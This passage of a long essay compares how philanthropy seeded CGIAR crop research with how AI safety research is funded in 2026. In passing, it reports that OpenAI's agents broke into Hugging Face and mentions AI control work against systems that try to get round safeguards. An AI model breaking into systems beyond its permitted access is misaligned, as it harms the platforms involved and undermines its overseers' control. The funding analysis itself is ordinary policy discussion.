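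Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, relied less on hypothetical scenarios and more on the dates when improved crops were released. The centres released their first high-yielding wheat to other countries in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, cowpeas in 1974, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. Across 90 developing countries, they compared crops that already had improved varieties with crops that did not, including nine minor ones, such as quinoa and taro, that breeders had largely ignored. Each comparison was within the same country and year, so a drought or a new road that affected all the crops would not distort the result. Before the releases, yields in both groups had followed the same trend. Ten years after a release, the improved crop's yield was 9 per cent higher relative to the others, and after 40 years it was 75 per cent higher.

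Gollin and colleagues then compared countries. A country that grew mostly rice in 1961 could use the new varieties almost twenty years before one that grew mostly cassava. They used each country's old mix of crops and the yield gains for each crop to estimate how much it stood to gain, and checked whether the countries that stood to gain more became richer. Incomes in the countries that grew wheat, rice and maize had grown at a similar rate to those in other countries before 1965, but pulled ahead from about 1975. They estimate that a ten-year delay in the new varieties would have left output per person in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010. Birth rates would have fallen more slowly, and there would have been 223 million more people.

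This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect on incomes could be less than half the central estimate. The calculation also leaves out changes in world prices and trade. Rice-growing countries may have had other advantages after 1965, such as East Asia's export factories. The economists controlled for each country's earlier growth and dependence on farming, but they could not account for everything that changed later.

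### Ten to one, or a thousand to one

Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, collected the published estimates of returns to CGIAR research and converted them to benefit-cost ratios. A benefit-cost ratio divides the value of a project's benefits by its cost, after adjusting both for interest so that a dollar in 1970 and a dollar in 2010 are comparable. The median ratio was about 10 to 1.

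Evaluators may have studied mainly the successes, so Alston and colleagues made a second calculation. They added up the benefits from nine studies of very successful varieties, which came to $1,783 billion, and credited the CGIAR with a quarter of that. This quarter was 7.5 times the $59.7 billion cost of everything the CGIAR and its first centres did from 1960 to 2010, including the failures. The quarter is an assumption, but the CGIAR would break even with only about 3 per cent of the credit.

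Gollin and colleagues' figures imply a far higher return. They estimate that a ten-year delay would have reduced output by $83 trillion between 1965 and 2010, roughly 1,400 times what the CGIAR cost. Most of the studies behind the ten-to-one ratio value only extra crops and savings on the farm, while the $83 trillion covers the whole economy, including the factories where former farm workers found jobs. Gollin and colleagues also attribute the entire difference to the centres, and none of it to national breeders or the governments that built irrigation. Alston and colleagues think economy-wide estimates deserve more scepticism. Ten to one is the safer figure, and it is still far better than the return on most public investments.

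National research in developing countries also returned about 10 to 1, so the centres were not clearly a better use of money than ordinary public institutes. The two are hard to compare, though, because they usually worked together.

These economists are not independent of the CGIAR or of each other. Evenson and Gollin wrote for the CGIAR's panel on impact assessment, which Gollin later chaired. A foundation that campaigns for agricultural research paid for the study by Alston and colleagues, which Gollin helped to review. The economists' methods are open to inspection and differ enough to be useful checks on one another, but sceptics might have chosen other assumptions.

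### Who lost, and what the land bore

Cheaper food helps buyers but can hurt farmers. Evenson and Gollin found in their 2003 summary for *Science*, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. A farmer whose costs fall by 10 per cent while the price falls by 20 per cent is usually worse off. A farmer with no suitable new variety gets the lower price without any savings.

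Many of those farmers lived in sub-Saharan Africa. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time there by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but most did badly. Suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s. IAASTD, an international assessment of farm science, called the Green Revolution's effects mixed. It reported that yields rose by 132 per cent in Latin America but by 11 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, where farmers farmed 88 per cent more land. It attributed only 36 per cent of Latin America's yield increase to better varieties and the rest to fertiliser and other inputs.

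The new varieties needed more fertiliser and water and displaced many traditional ones. None of the main estimates subtracts the cost of polluted rivers, depleted groundwater or lost crop diversity. They do include one environmental benefit. Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields reduced cropland, or at least slowed its growth, which spared some forest and grassland. Nobody has weighed the damage against the spared land, so the net effect on the environment is unknown.

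IATP, an American advocacy group for small farmers, goes further and denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of falling hunger. It accuses Evenson and Gollin of relying on how hard it is to imagine an alternative. That is a fair complaint about one passage in *Science*, where, as Mantell (2003) reported, they wrote that "it is unclear what alternative scenario" could have fed a growing population with less environmental harm. But it doesn't rebut the later study by Gollin and colleagues, which compares crops and countries that received new varieties at different times. Land reform or better food distribution might also have reduced hunger, perhaps greatly, but these studies do not test either.

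### What an early start is worth

The foundations can claim only the part of these benefits that would not have come without them. If a field produces a net benefit of B a year, and seed funding brings it forward by d years, the funder's contribution is roughly B times d. In a hypothetical example, a foundation spends $50 million to start a field, which then produces $100 million a year in benefits after subtracting everyone's later costs. Over 40 years, the total is $4 billion.

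| Without the foundation, governments would have acted | Foundation's contribution | Share of the total | Benefit per dollar of seed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year later | $100 million | 2.5 per cent | $2 |
| 5 years later | $500 million | 12.5 per cent | $10 |
| 15 years later | $1.5 billion | 37.5 per cent | $30 |
| Never | $4 billion | 100 per cent | $80 |

The same grant does modestly in the first row and very well in the last, although the field and its discoveries are identical. The benefits in the last row also depended on government money, so crediting $4 billion to the foundation and another $4 billion to the governments would count the same benefits twice.

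A funder never knows d in advance, and even a small chance of the last row can account for most of the expected contribution. If there is a 90 per cent chance that governments would have acted a year later and a 10 per cent chance that they never would have, the expected contribution is $490 million, of which $400 million comes from the chance that they never would have acted.

The formula also assumes that the benefit is the same every year. If the benefit is still growing, a late start costs more, because the field remains behind for decades. Gollin and colleagues estimated that the output lost by 2010 would have been $83 trillion if the Green Revolution had been delayed by ten years, $167 trillion if it had been delayed by 25 years, and $209 trillion if it had never happened. The ten-year delay would have caused 40 per cent of the full loss, although ten years is only 22 per cent of the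 period from 1965 to 2010.

Gollin and colleagues guess that without the centres, crop research would have been delayed by at least ten years. Some of the history of rice suggests a shorter delay. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization was already crossing Japanese and tropical types in the 1950s, and the University of the Philippines bred an important modern variety at about the same time as IR8. But India's national rice programme made only a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the new rice institute averaged more than 2,500. Other breeders might soon have produced one or two good varieties, but probably not a steady supply.

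Without the foundations, the delay would have been even shorter if governments had eventually built such centres themselves. A Mexican official had proposed one in 1950, and USAID was helping to pay for them by 1969. A head start of three to ten years seems plausible, though no one has estimated it.

In this case, the length of the delay, d, hardly affects whether the return was high. A ten-year delay costs about $8 trillion per year if the loss is spread evenly. If the real net benefit were only one per cent of that, a single year would be worth $80 billion. The two foundations gave the centres $44.4 million in the 1970s, and even ten times that sum would be tiny by comparison. Few fields are worth so much per year, so for most of them a funder would need a good estimate of d before claiming a high return.

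Much of the benefit also came from work that governments paid for. The first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35 per cent of India's irrigated and rain-fed rice land, according to the Indian research that Evenson and Gollin summarise. Later varieties with resistance to pests and disease raised the share to more than 80 per cent. Across all crops and regions, the gains from breeding were largest in the 1980s and 1990s, when no foundation was among the CGIAR's ten largest donors. If governments had stopped funding the research in 1975, the Green Revolution would still have started earlier because of the foundations, but it would have been much smaller.

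### Half a century of public money

The public money lasted, but unevenly. The table shows the CGIAR's annual spending in 2016 dollars, as Alston and colleagues calculate it. The last row is an estimate based on the 2024 budget, which Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026) puts at about $1 billion, and on the rise in American prices of a little over a quarter between 2016 and 2024.

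| Period | Spending per year, 2016 dollars |
|---|---|
| 1972–76 | $153 million |
| 1982–86 | $409 million |
| 1992–96 | $500 million |
| 2002–05 | $509 million |
| 2012–16 | $972 million |
| 2018 | $824 million |
| 2024 | About $780 million |

Spending grew quickly until the mid-1980s, and in the 1990s it fell by about 1 per cent a year. Donors, alarmed by a jump in world food prices, then raised annual funding from $566 million in 2007 to $1,079 million in 2014. Funding dropped by 22 per cent over the next three years. Governments evidently give more in response to food crises and lose interest when prices come down.

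Funding for research to raise farm productivity, the work that the foundations began, grew more slowly than the CGIAR's total budget. Its share of spending fell from 70 per cent in 1972–76 to 34 per cent in 2002–05. In 2016 dollars, it received about $107 million a year in the first period, $164 million in 1982–86 and $173 million in 2002–05, so it barely increased in the last twenty years while the total budget grew.

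The United States provided 18.7 per cent of the CGIAR's money in 1972 and about the same share in 2017, when it gave $149.9 million out of $812 million. The CGIAR had dozens of donors, and the United States was the largest in 35 of the first 46 years. Low- and middle-income countries never took over much of the cost. Together they provided 8.5 per cent in 2017, although China, India and Brazil now do about 30 per cent of the world's public agricultural research.

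### After USAID

Until it closed in 2025, USAID paid about $150 million a year for agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. About a third went to 17 laboratories at American universities, and all but one received orders to stop work. Reuters' *Cuts to USAID halt US farm research at universities, sources say* (2025) reported that research had stopped at universities in 13 states. In AgWeb's *Ag Research and Export Markets At Risk Without USAID*, one scientist said that nobody was now feeding the disease-resistant chickens that a ten-year project had bred.

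The loss to the CGIAR's centres is harder to establish. If a third of the $150 million went to American universities, at most $100 million a year was left for the centres and companies. The American contribution in 2017 was 50 per cent larger than that, so either the United States had already reduced its support or the two figures cover different grants. Some projects may also have survived the move to the State Department. A loss of $100 million to $150 million would be 10 to 15 per cent of the 2024 budget, which would be serious for the centres but would not close the whole system.

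The CGIAR seems to be receiving far less money than it hoped for. For 2025 it wanted at least $370 million for its pooled fund, the money that donors give to the network as a whole or to its main programmes, and it also drew up a more hopeful plan for $442 million. It was aiming for $2 billion a year from all sources by 2030. The pooled budget for 2026 is about $221 million, half of the more hopeful figure for 2025, judging by the $177 million assigned to research programmes, which the CGIAR says is 80 per cent of the total. The targets were ambitious before USAID closed, so its closure can't explain the whole shortfall.

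There is little sign that another government replaced the American money. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* reports that Britain was cutting its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income and France planned to cut its aid budget by 37 per cent in 2025. The governments that had shared the cost with the United States were short of aid money at the same time. A group with many donors is safer than a centre with one, but the advantage is much smaller when all the donors are rich countries with similar politics.

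In late 2026 the CGIAR still has 15 centres and a working budget, but its prospects are poor. In June two men who have supported the centres for decades called its financial future uncertain. One heads the Crawford Fund, an Australian body that promotes farm research, and the other heads an American food-security group. They asked donors to give at least 75 per cent of their money as general support, when only about a third now goes to the network or its established programmes. They also blamed the CGIAR for taking on too many goals and for its expensive headquarters, and suggested considering mergers for every centre with a budget below $50 million.

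Philanthropy is again a leading funder, and was well before USAID closed. The Gates Foundation was the CGIAR's largest donor in 2011, with $77.5 million in 2016 dollars, and the second largest in 2017, with $97.6 million, or 12 per cent of the total. Without the American contribution, it would have been first in 2017, with about 15 per cent of the remainder. It has probably returned to first place since then, unless it has cut its own giving. But it has not replaced government funding. A livestock laboratory in Florida that lost most of its funding told AgWeb that Gates money could not make up the difference. In 1972 American foundations paid 49 per cent of the CGIAR's costs, which were then about a seventh of what they are now.

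## Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

Philanthropists paid for much of the early independent work on AI safety, and governments have not taken over the funding of the field. In 2026, philanthropic giving is growing far faster than public spending. Most of the public money pays for governments' own testing of AI systems, and little of it reaches outside researchers. AI companies may well spend more than philanthropists and governments together, but no reliable total is public.

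### The philanthropists

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

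A commitment can cover several years of work. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the survey of early fields, recommended the funding with a colleague. If all $68 million counts towards 2026, that year's total includes about $45 million that Epoch will spend later. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Research spending in 2026 will therefore be well below $1 billion, though still much higher than in 2025.

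Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grantees, as Weaver and his officers did. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant goes towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The estimates below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, from the summer of 2026.

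| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Tuna and Moskovitz | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's funds | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
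| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20m |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is twice what it moved in the first half of the year. The digest's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is about $50 million higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, probably because the digest counts a wider set of grants. Some money may appear twice, since these funders sometimes give to one another.

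The seven funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and will give $1.77 billion in 2026, according to the digest's forecast. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 75 per cent to 56 per cent, although its giving would more than double. That would help its grantees, many of which want most of their money to come from other donors. An organisation that limits Coefficient Giving to half its budget has to raise at least as much from other sources as it accepts from Coefficient Giving.

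Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. It put climate giving at $9 billion to $15 billion, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The AI safety figure looks high, because Coefficient Giving and Longview each gave less than half as much in 2024 as in 2025. The ratio was probably higher than 20 to 1, unless the estimate used a broader definition of AI safety.

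### What governments do themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Geoffrey Irving, until recently its chief scientist, describes their work in *Reflections on AISI*. The staff try to break AI companies' existing safeguards, such as those meant to stop people using a chatbot to develop biological weapons. When the Institute began to study how people might lose control of an AI system, no company had defences against this, so its researchers simulated some and attacked them.

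Philanthropy helped pay for the methods and training behind this work. Coefficient Giving funded Redwood's early research on AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it tries to get round its safeguards, and the British institute now works on control too. Coefficient Giving also supported tests of hacking and biological skills that national institutes have adopted, and paid for courses that some of the British institute's staff took. These examples show that a government can take up a field's methods and people without taking over its funding, but they don't show how often the grants have this effect, because Coefficient Giving chose them to attract other donors.

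The American equivalent has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies around $80 million for the British institute. The American centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could let politics influence the findings, while others think it might bring the centre more money.

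Both governments plan to spend more. On 24 October, HM Treasury promised the British institute an additional £120 million (about $160 million) for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In the United States, the administration has requested an increase in the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut the budget of the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had specified.

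Congress has not agreed to the American increase. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) shows that the Senate's version of that law was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

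If Congress granted the full $28 million and Britain spent its extra £120 million evenly over three years, the two institutes would together have about $160 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what the seven philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. The public share would rise in later years if the philanthropists' 2026 commitments turned out to be unusually large, but governments would still be far from being the main funders.

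### Public grants to outside researchers

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million. The money came from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from philanthropists, and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

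The AI Security Institute combined staff judgement with peer review to select projects. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff read more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty received grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying what an AI system should remember about its users and what it should deliberately forget. Few of the usual AI safety organisations would have hired them, so the programme probably brought in some people whom philanthropists had missed.

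The AI Security Institute promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

Canada contributed through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs grants for the country's AI safety institute. CIFAR (2026) chose four of the Alignment Project's researchers to receive $165,000 each for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars. It supports 16 safety projects in all.

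In the United States, a philanthropist paid a government agency to fund the field. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, as partners. It funded research on making AI systems cope with extreme events and detecting when they behave unsafely. The programme gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in its first year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. If NSF used it all in the first year, the grant covered 46 per cent of the awards.

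Joint funding of this kind can draw in a cautious agency, and university scientists may trust an NSF grant more than one from an unfamiliar donor. But this programme did not lead to larger, lasting public support. The first year's awards equalled about 0.15 per cent of NSF's current research account, and the agency has archived the programme's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF may still pay for similar work through its ordinary grants.

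| Programme | Money | Who does the research | Known private contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80m a year | Mostly its own staff | Not applicable |
| US AI standards centre | $10m to $11m a year | Mostly its own staff | Not applicable |
| Alignment Project | £27m (about $36m) in the first round | 60 outside projects | £5.6m from OpenAI, other sums unknown |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9m in the first year | 11 outside projects | $5m from Open Philanthropy |

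The two grant programmes gave outside researchers about $47 million. Governments provided at most $40 million of that, even if none of Open Philanthropy's money went into the first-year awards. Coefficient Giving committed nearly nine times as much in August 2026. The public total is higher because there are other public grants, including those for Canada's 12 other projects, but there is no sign of a public grant programme on the philanthropists' scale.

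The American government can find large sums for AI when it wants to. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research, although it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Very little of that money is likely to go towards making AI safer.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests "heavily" in its own safety research, but gives a figure only for its $7.5 million donation to the Alignment Project. Anthropic also does its safety research in-house, including work on how its models reach their answers.

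This work is probably expensive. If a company had 150 safety researchers and each cost $1 million a year in pay and other expenses, it would spend $150 million before buying any computing time. Three such companies would together spend five times the budget of the British institute. These figures are hypothetical, but they aren't unreasonably high for an industry that pays its researchers so well.

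Even a company's accountants might struggle to work out how much it spends on safety research, because that research overlaps with making a better product. Geoffrey Irving helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This became the main method of alignment, and it is also one reason people find chatbots useful. A company could reasonably count all, half or none of the money it spends on the method as safety research.

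Companies have the best access to the most advanced models, and some experiments are hard to do anywhere else. Irving once thought that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged at companies. He later called this "a bad take", because their safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He now runs an independent organisation and needs donors to agree with him, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and knew their safety work first-hand.

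### From government back to philanthropy

Irving's new organisation, Resolution, shows money and people moving in the opposite direction to a handoff from philanthropy to government. He started it in June 2026, under the name Sequent, with two colleagues from the British institute's alignment team and several researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how AI systems learn. More of the Institute's alignment researchers are joining them. The Institute's team had run the Alignment Project, and one of Resolution's founders, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led its strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

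Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution became public in the week of 10 July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder for now, calls it the largest AI safety grant it has ever made.

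At full size, the grant would be more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project, which supported 60 projects in eight countries. It would also equal about two years of the British institute's budget. The organisation may give some of it to other researchers, because the base includes a small budget for such grants.

Much of Resolution's research will be theoretical. One aim is to prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough time and data, a method of training an AI system reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Mathematicians have proofs like this for some simpler learning methods but not for the neural networks behind modern AI. One method of interest is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge decide who is right. A proof might show that honest arguments win when both systems argue as well as possible. That would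 be of little use if real training never made them that good, so debate theorists also need people who study how networks learn.

Resolution argues that its research requires a large organisation. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI systems for much of the research, which requires a lot of computing power. AI companies may also refuse to share their best models with small groups that cannot keep them secure. The founders chose not to join an AI company, partly because they "might need to yell" if they found that alignment was harder than people hoped. They admit that every one of their research bets could fail, and that AI systems may not be able to do the work in time.

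Irving's own account does not justify treating the founders' departure as proof that governments can't support this research. He was moving back to California for family reasons, called the Institute his favourite job so far and planned to remain an adviser. He also thought that the bureaucratic friction there had lessened. The Institute still had a budget and was looking for a replacement.

Britain has still lost part of a team that its government hired and supported for its first years, and a philanthropist now pays those people to work elsewhere. Some of them would have done alignment research at the Institute anyway, so not everything Resolution achieves can be credited to the grant. Their departure may also help explain why the second round of the Alignment Project did not open, although the Institute has given no reason. But Resolution can buy far more computing than the Alignment Project's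 typical grantee, and it can criticise governments more freely than civil servants can.

### Donations tied to AI shares

Some of the philanthropic money now depends on the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that can appoint OpenAI's board, owns 26 per cent of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued that stake at about $130 billion in October. The foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025. By the summer of 2026 it had granted $130 million, and it planned to give $1 billion to all causes during the year.

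The *Bulletin* estimates that the foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety, but the foundation has not promised that sum. It also defines its work on "AI resilience" to include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Its $1 billion for 2026 is less than 1 per cent of the value of its shares. If it spent 5 per cent a year, as American foundations usually do, it would give away $6.5 billion.

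Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is the other large source of funding. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Under a programme for early employees, the company added three dollars for every dollar they donated, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching. None of these pledges guarantees a particular sum for AI safety, and the value of the shares will change before their owners give them away.

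In October Anthropic also promised a new public benefit fund 5 per cent of its shares, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The fund may spend little on safety research. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep its safety work inside the company and intends the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps to help workers whose jobs AI affects.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes, and he made it when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares. If 2% of that money went to AI safety, the field would receive $800 million a year, more than the seven funders in the table gave combined in 2025. Coefficient Giving is helping its grantees grow now,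 partly so that they can use such money well if it comes.

Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's largest known backer was Coefficient Giving, whose main donors made their fortune from Facebook. If Redwood's next donors held mostly OpenAI or Anthropic shares, a damning report could make them poorer. A general fall in AI shares could also reduce donations just as the companies were cutting their own safety budgets.

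## Which lessons hold for AI safety research

People who want to repeat the success of molecular biology or the Green Revolution usually advise donors to fund a single young field under an officer they trust, train people whom public agencies can later hire, produce a result that officials can see, build an institution that several governments can join, and plan their own exit. The older cases support each of these five recommendations to some degree, but AI safety research moves faster, has different funders and may matter less to governments.

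### One young field and one trusted officer

In a May 2026 essay on FreakTakes, Eric Gilliam urged donors with new AI fortunes, and the OpenAI Foundation in particular, to concentrate their funding. He wants them to find people like Weaver, give each of them a very young field and trust them through years of poor results. Scientific panels tend to favour work that a field already accepts, and venture capitalists want profits within ten years, so neither specialises in starting new fields. Gilliam thinks AI donors could afford several such people at once, but could not get the same results by spreading their money thinly. He also thinks each officer should move on when other funders arrive.

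Gilliam writes about science in general and doesn't discuss AI safety. His argument fits AI safety in one respect, because researchers still disagree about which methods could keep a very capable AI system safe. A panel might reject an odd proposal that a well-informed officer would fund. Some grantmakers already concentrate their funding heavily. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, describes a narrow focus on projects that might delay or prevent a superintelligence that does not share human aims.

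AI safety already depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, so a mistake by its staff can leave a gap in the whole field. In 2025, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been too slow to act on its view that better AI systems made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of this work in the meantime. When Weaver passed over a subject, as he did with most of nutrition, other funders were more likely to be available.

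Suitable officers are also scarce. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. If they gave away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Weaver and his three colleagues had roughly $12 million each in today's prices. The work is similar, since a good grantmaker also recruits founders and helps design projects.

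More grantmakers might not have been enough, though. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

### Trained people and visible results

Coefficient Giving argues for training researchers. One of its grantees, MATS, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. Bioethics is the best precedent, because the scholars the Kennedy Institute hired early were ready when a federal commission needed advice. Training researchers is also a fairly safe investment, since a donor does not have to guess which agency will need them or when.

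But MATS probably attracts people who already want such careers, so some of the 80 per cent would have entered the field anyway. The figure also doesn't show how many joined public agencies. Agencies also have to want outside experts. Dutch doctors kept control of medical ethics, and more bioethicists would probably not have changed that.

The advice to produce visible results has a good precedent in Rockefeller's giving long before the Green Revolution. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The General Education Board* describes how this Rockefeller charity paid for farm demonstrations with the US Department of Agriculture from 1906. Field agents persuaded each community's best farmers to try new seed, fertiliser and methods on part of their land, where neighbours could see the harvest. The programme created more than 100,000 demonstration farms, and in 1914 Congress set up a federal service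 to do similar work. Choosing the best farmers made the new methods convincing, though it must also have made them look better than they were.

Public funders sometimes support research before it has visible results. Britain's Medical Research Council backed Perutz when he had almost nothing to show, because its secretary trusted the physicist who recommended him. Visible results matter more to officials who must justify spending to a finance ministry or voters.

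### A shared institution and a planned exit

Admirers of the CGIAR recommend building a programme that governments can join. The guests at Bellagio disagreed about development but could all support research centres that already existed. AI safety has one small programme of this kind, the Alignment Project, which receives public money from Britain, Canada and Australia.

But the CGIAR's donors gradually attached conditions to most of their money, and its centres became very hard to reform. A government that joins an AI institute could use such conditions to steer the institute's research. The crop centres also had an easier task, because a country that gave money for wheat research in Mexico lost nothing when its neighbour used the seed. Governments that see AI as a source of military or commercial advantage may be less willing to share research.

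Gilliam advises the officer to move on, which is a simple exit plan. An exit plan can keep grantees from depending on one donor, as the Whitaker Foundation's matching rule did. But exit plans did not bring governments into any of the earlier fields, and if a donor leaves before another funder is ready, the work may end.

### Eighteen years or a few months

Weaver had about 18 years between the start of his programme and the plan to withdraw. AI safety donors can't count on having that long. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* predicted that 2025 might bring several record-setting AI systems, each a few weeks or months after the last. A three-year grant, the usual length under Weaver, could outlast several generations of models, and a safeguard that worked when the grant began might fail on the models released by its end.

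Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, leading models had some of those abilities.

Rapid AI progress weakens the case for waiting through years of failed experiments. It also makes a twenty-year exit plan nearly useless, because nobody knows what the field will need by then. It weakens the case for short training courses less, and it makes visible results more urgent. The farm demonstrations are an encouraging comparison, because the government took them over after only eight years. Coefficient Giving has already been making AI safety grants for about ten years, so its grantees have earlier work to build on.

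AI may also make the research faster, as the founders of Resolution hope. If AI systems could do a year of alignment research in a month, 18 years of work would take 18 months. That would strengthen Gilliam's case. But companies could use the same systems to build more capable AI, and safety researchers might then gain no time.

### Companies as builders and funders

Many AI safety researchers depend on companies that are developing the technology they study, which Weaver's biologists did not. This makes it less certain that paying to train researchers will supply public agencies with staff. MATS alumni, for example, also work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his own move from a funder to a company. He had led a team studying how much was at stake in advanced AI, and was leaving to help design the character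 of Anthropic's models. People like him may do more good at a company than in a ministry, but the company could afford to train them itself.

Safety donors have also funded AI companies directly. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). That is more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received in its first four years as a charity.

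The lesson about exit plans applies less well to AI safety than the lesson about training. When Weaver left American molecular biology, the NIH was already paying for a great deal of it. If philanthropists left AI safety now, companies would become the main funders by default, and their own researchers do not claim to have the problem under control. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

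Philanthropy may become less independent of AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand because Anthropic and its founders have pledged to give away many shares. That possibility strengthens the case for an institution with several public funders, which would not have to rely on the companies whose products it studied.

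### An accident that does not happen

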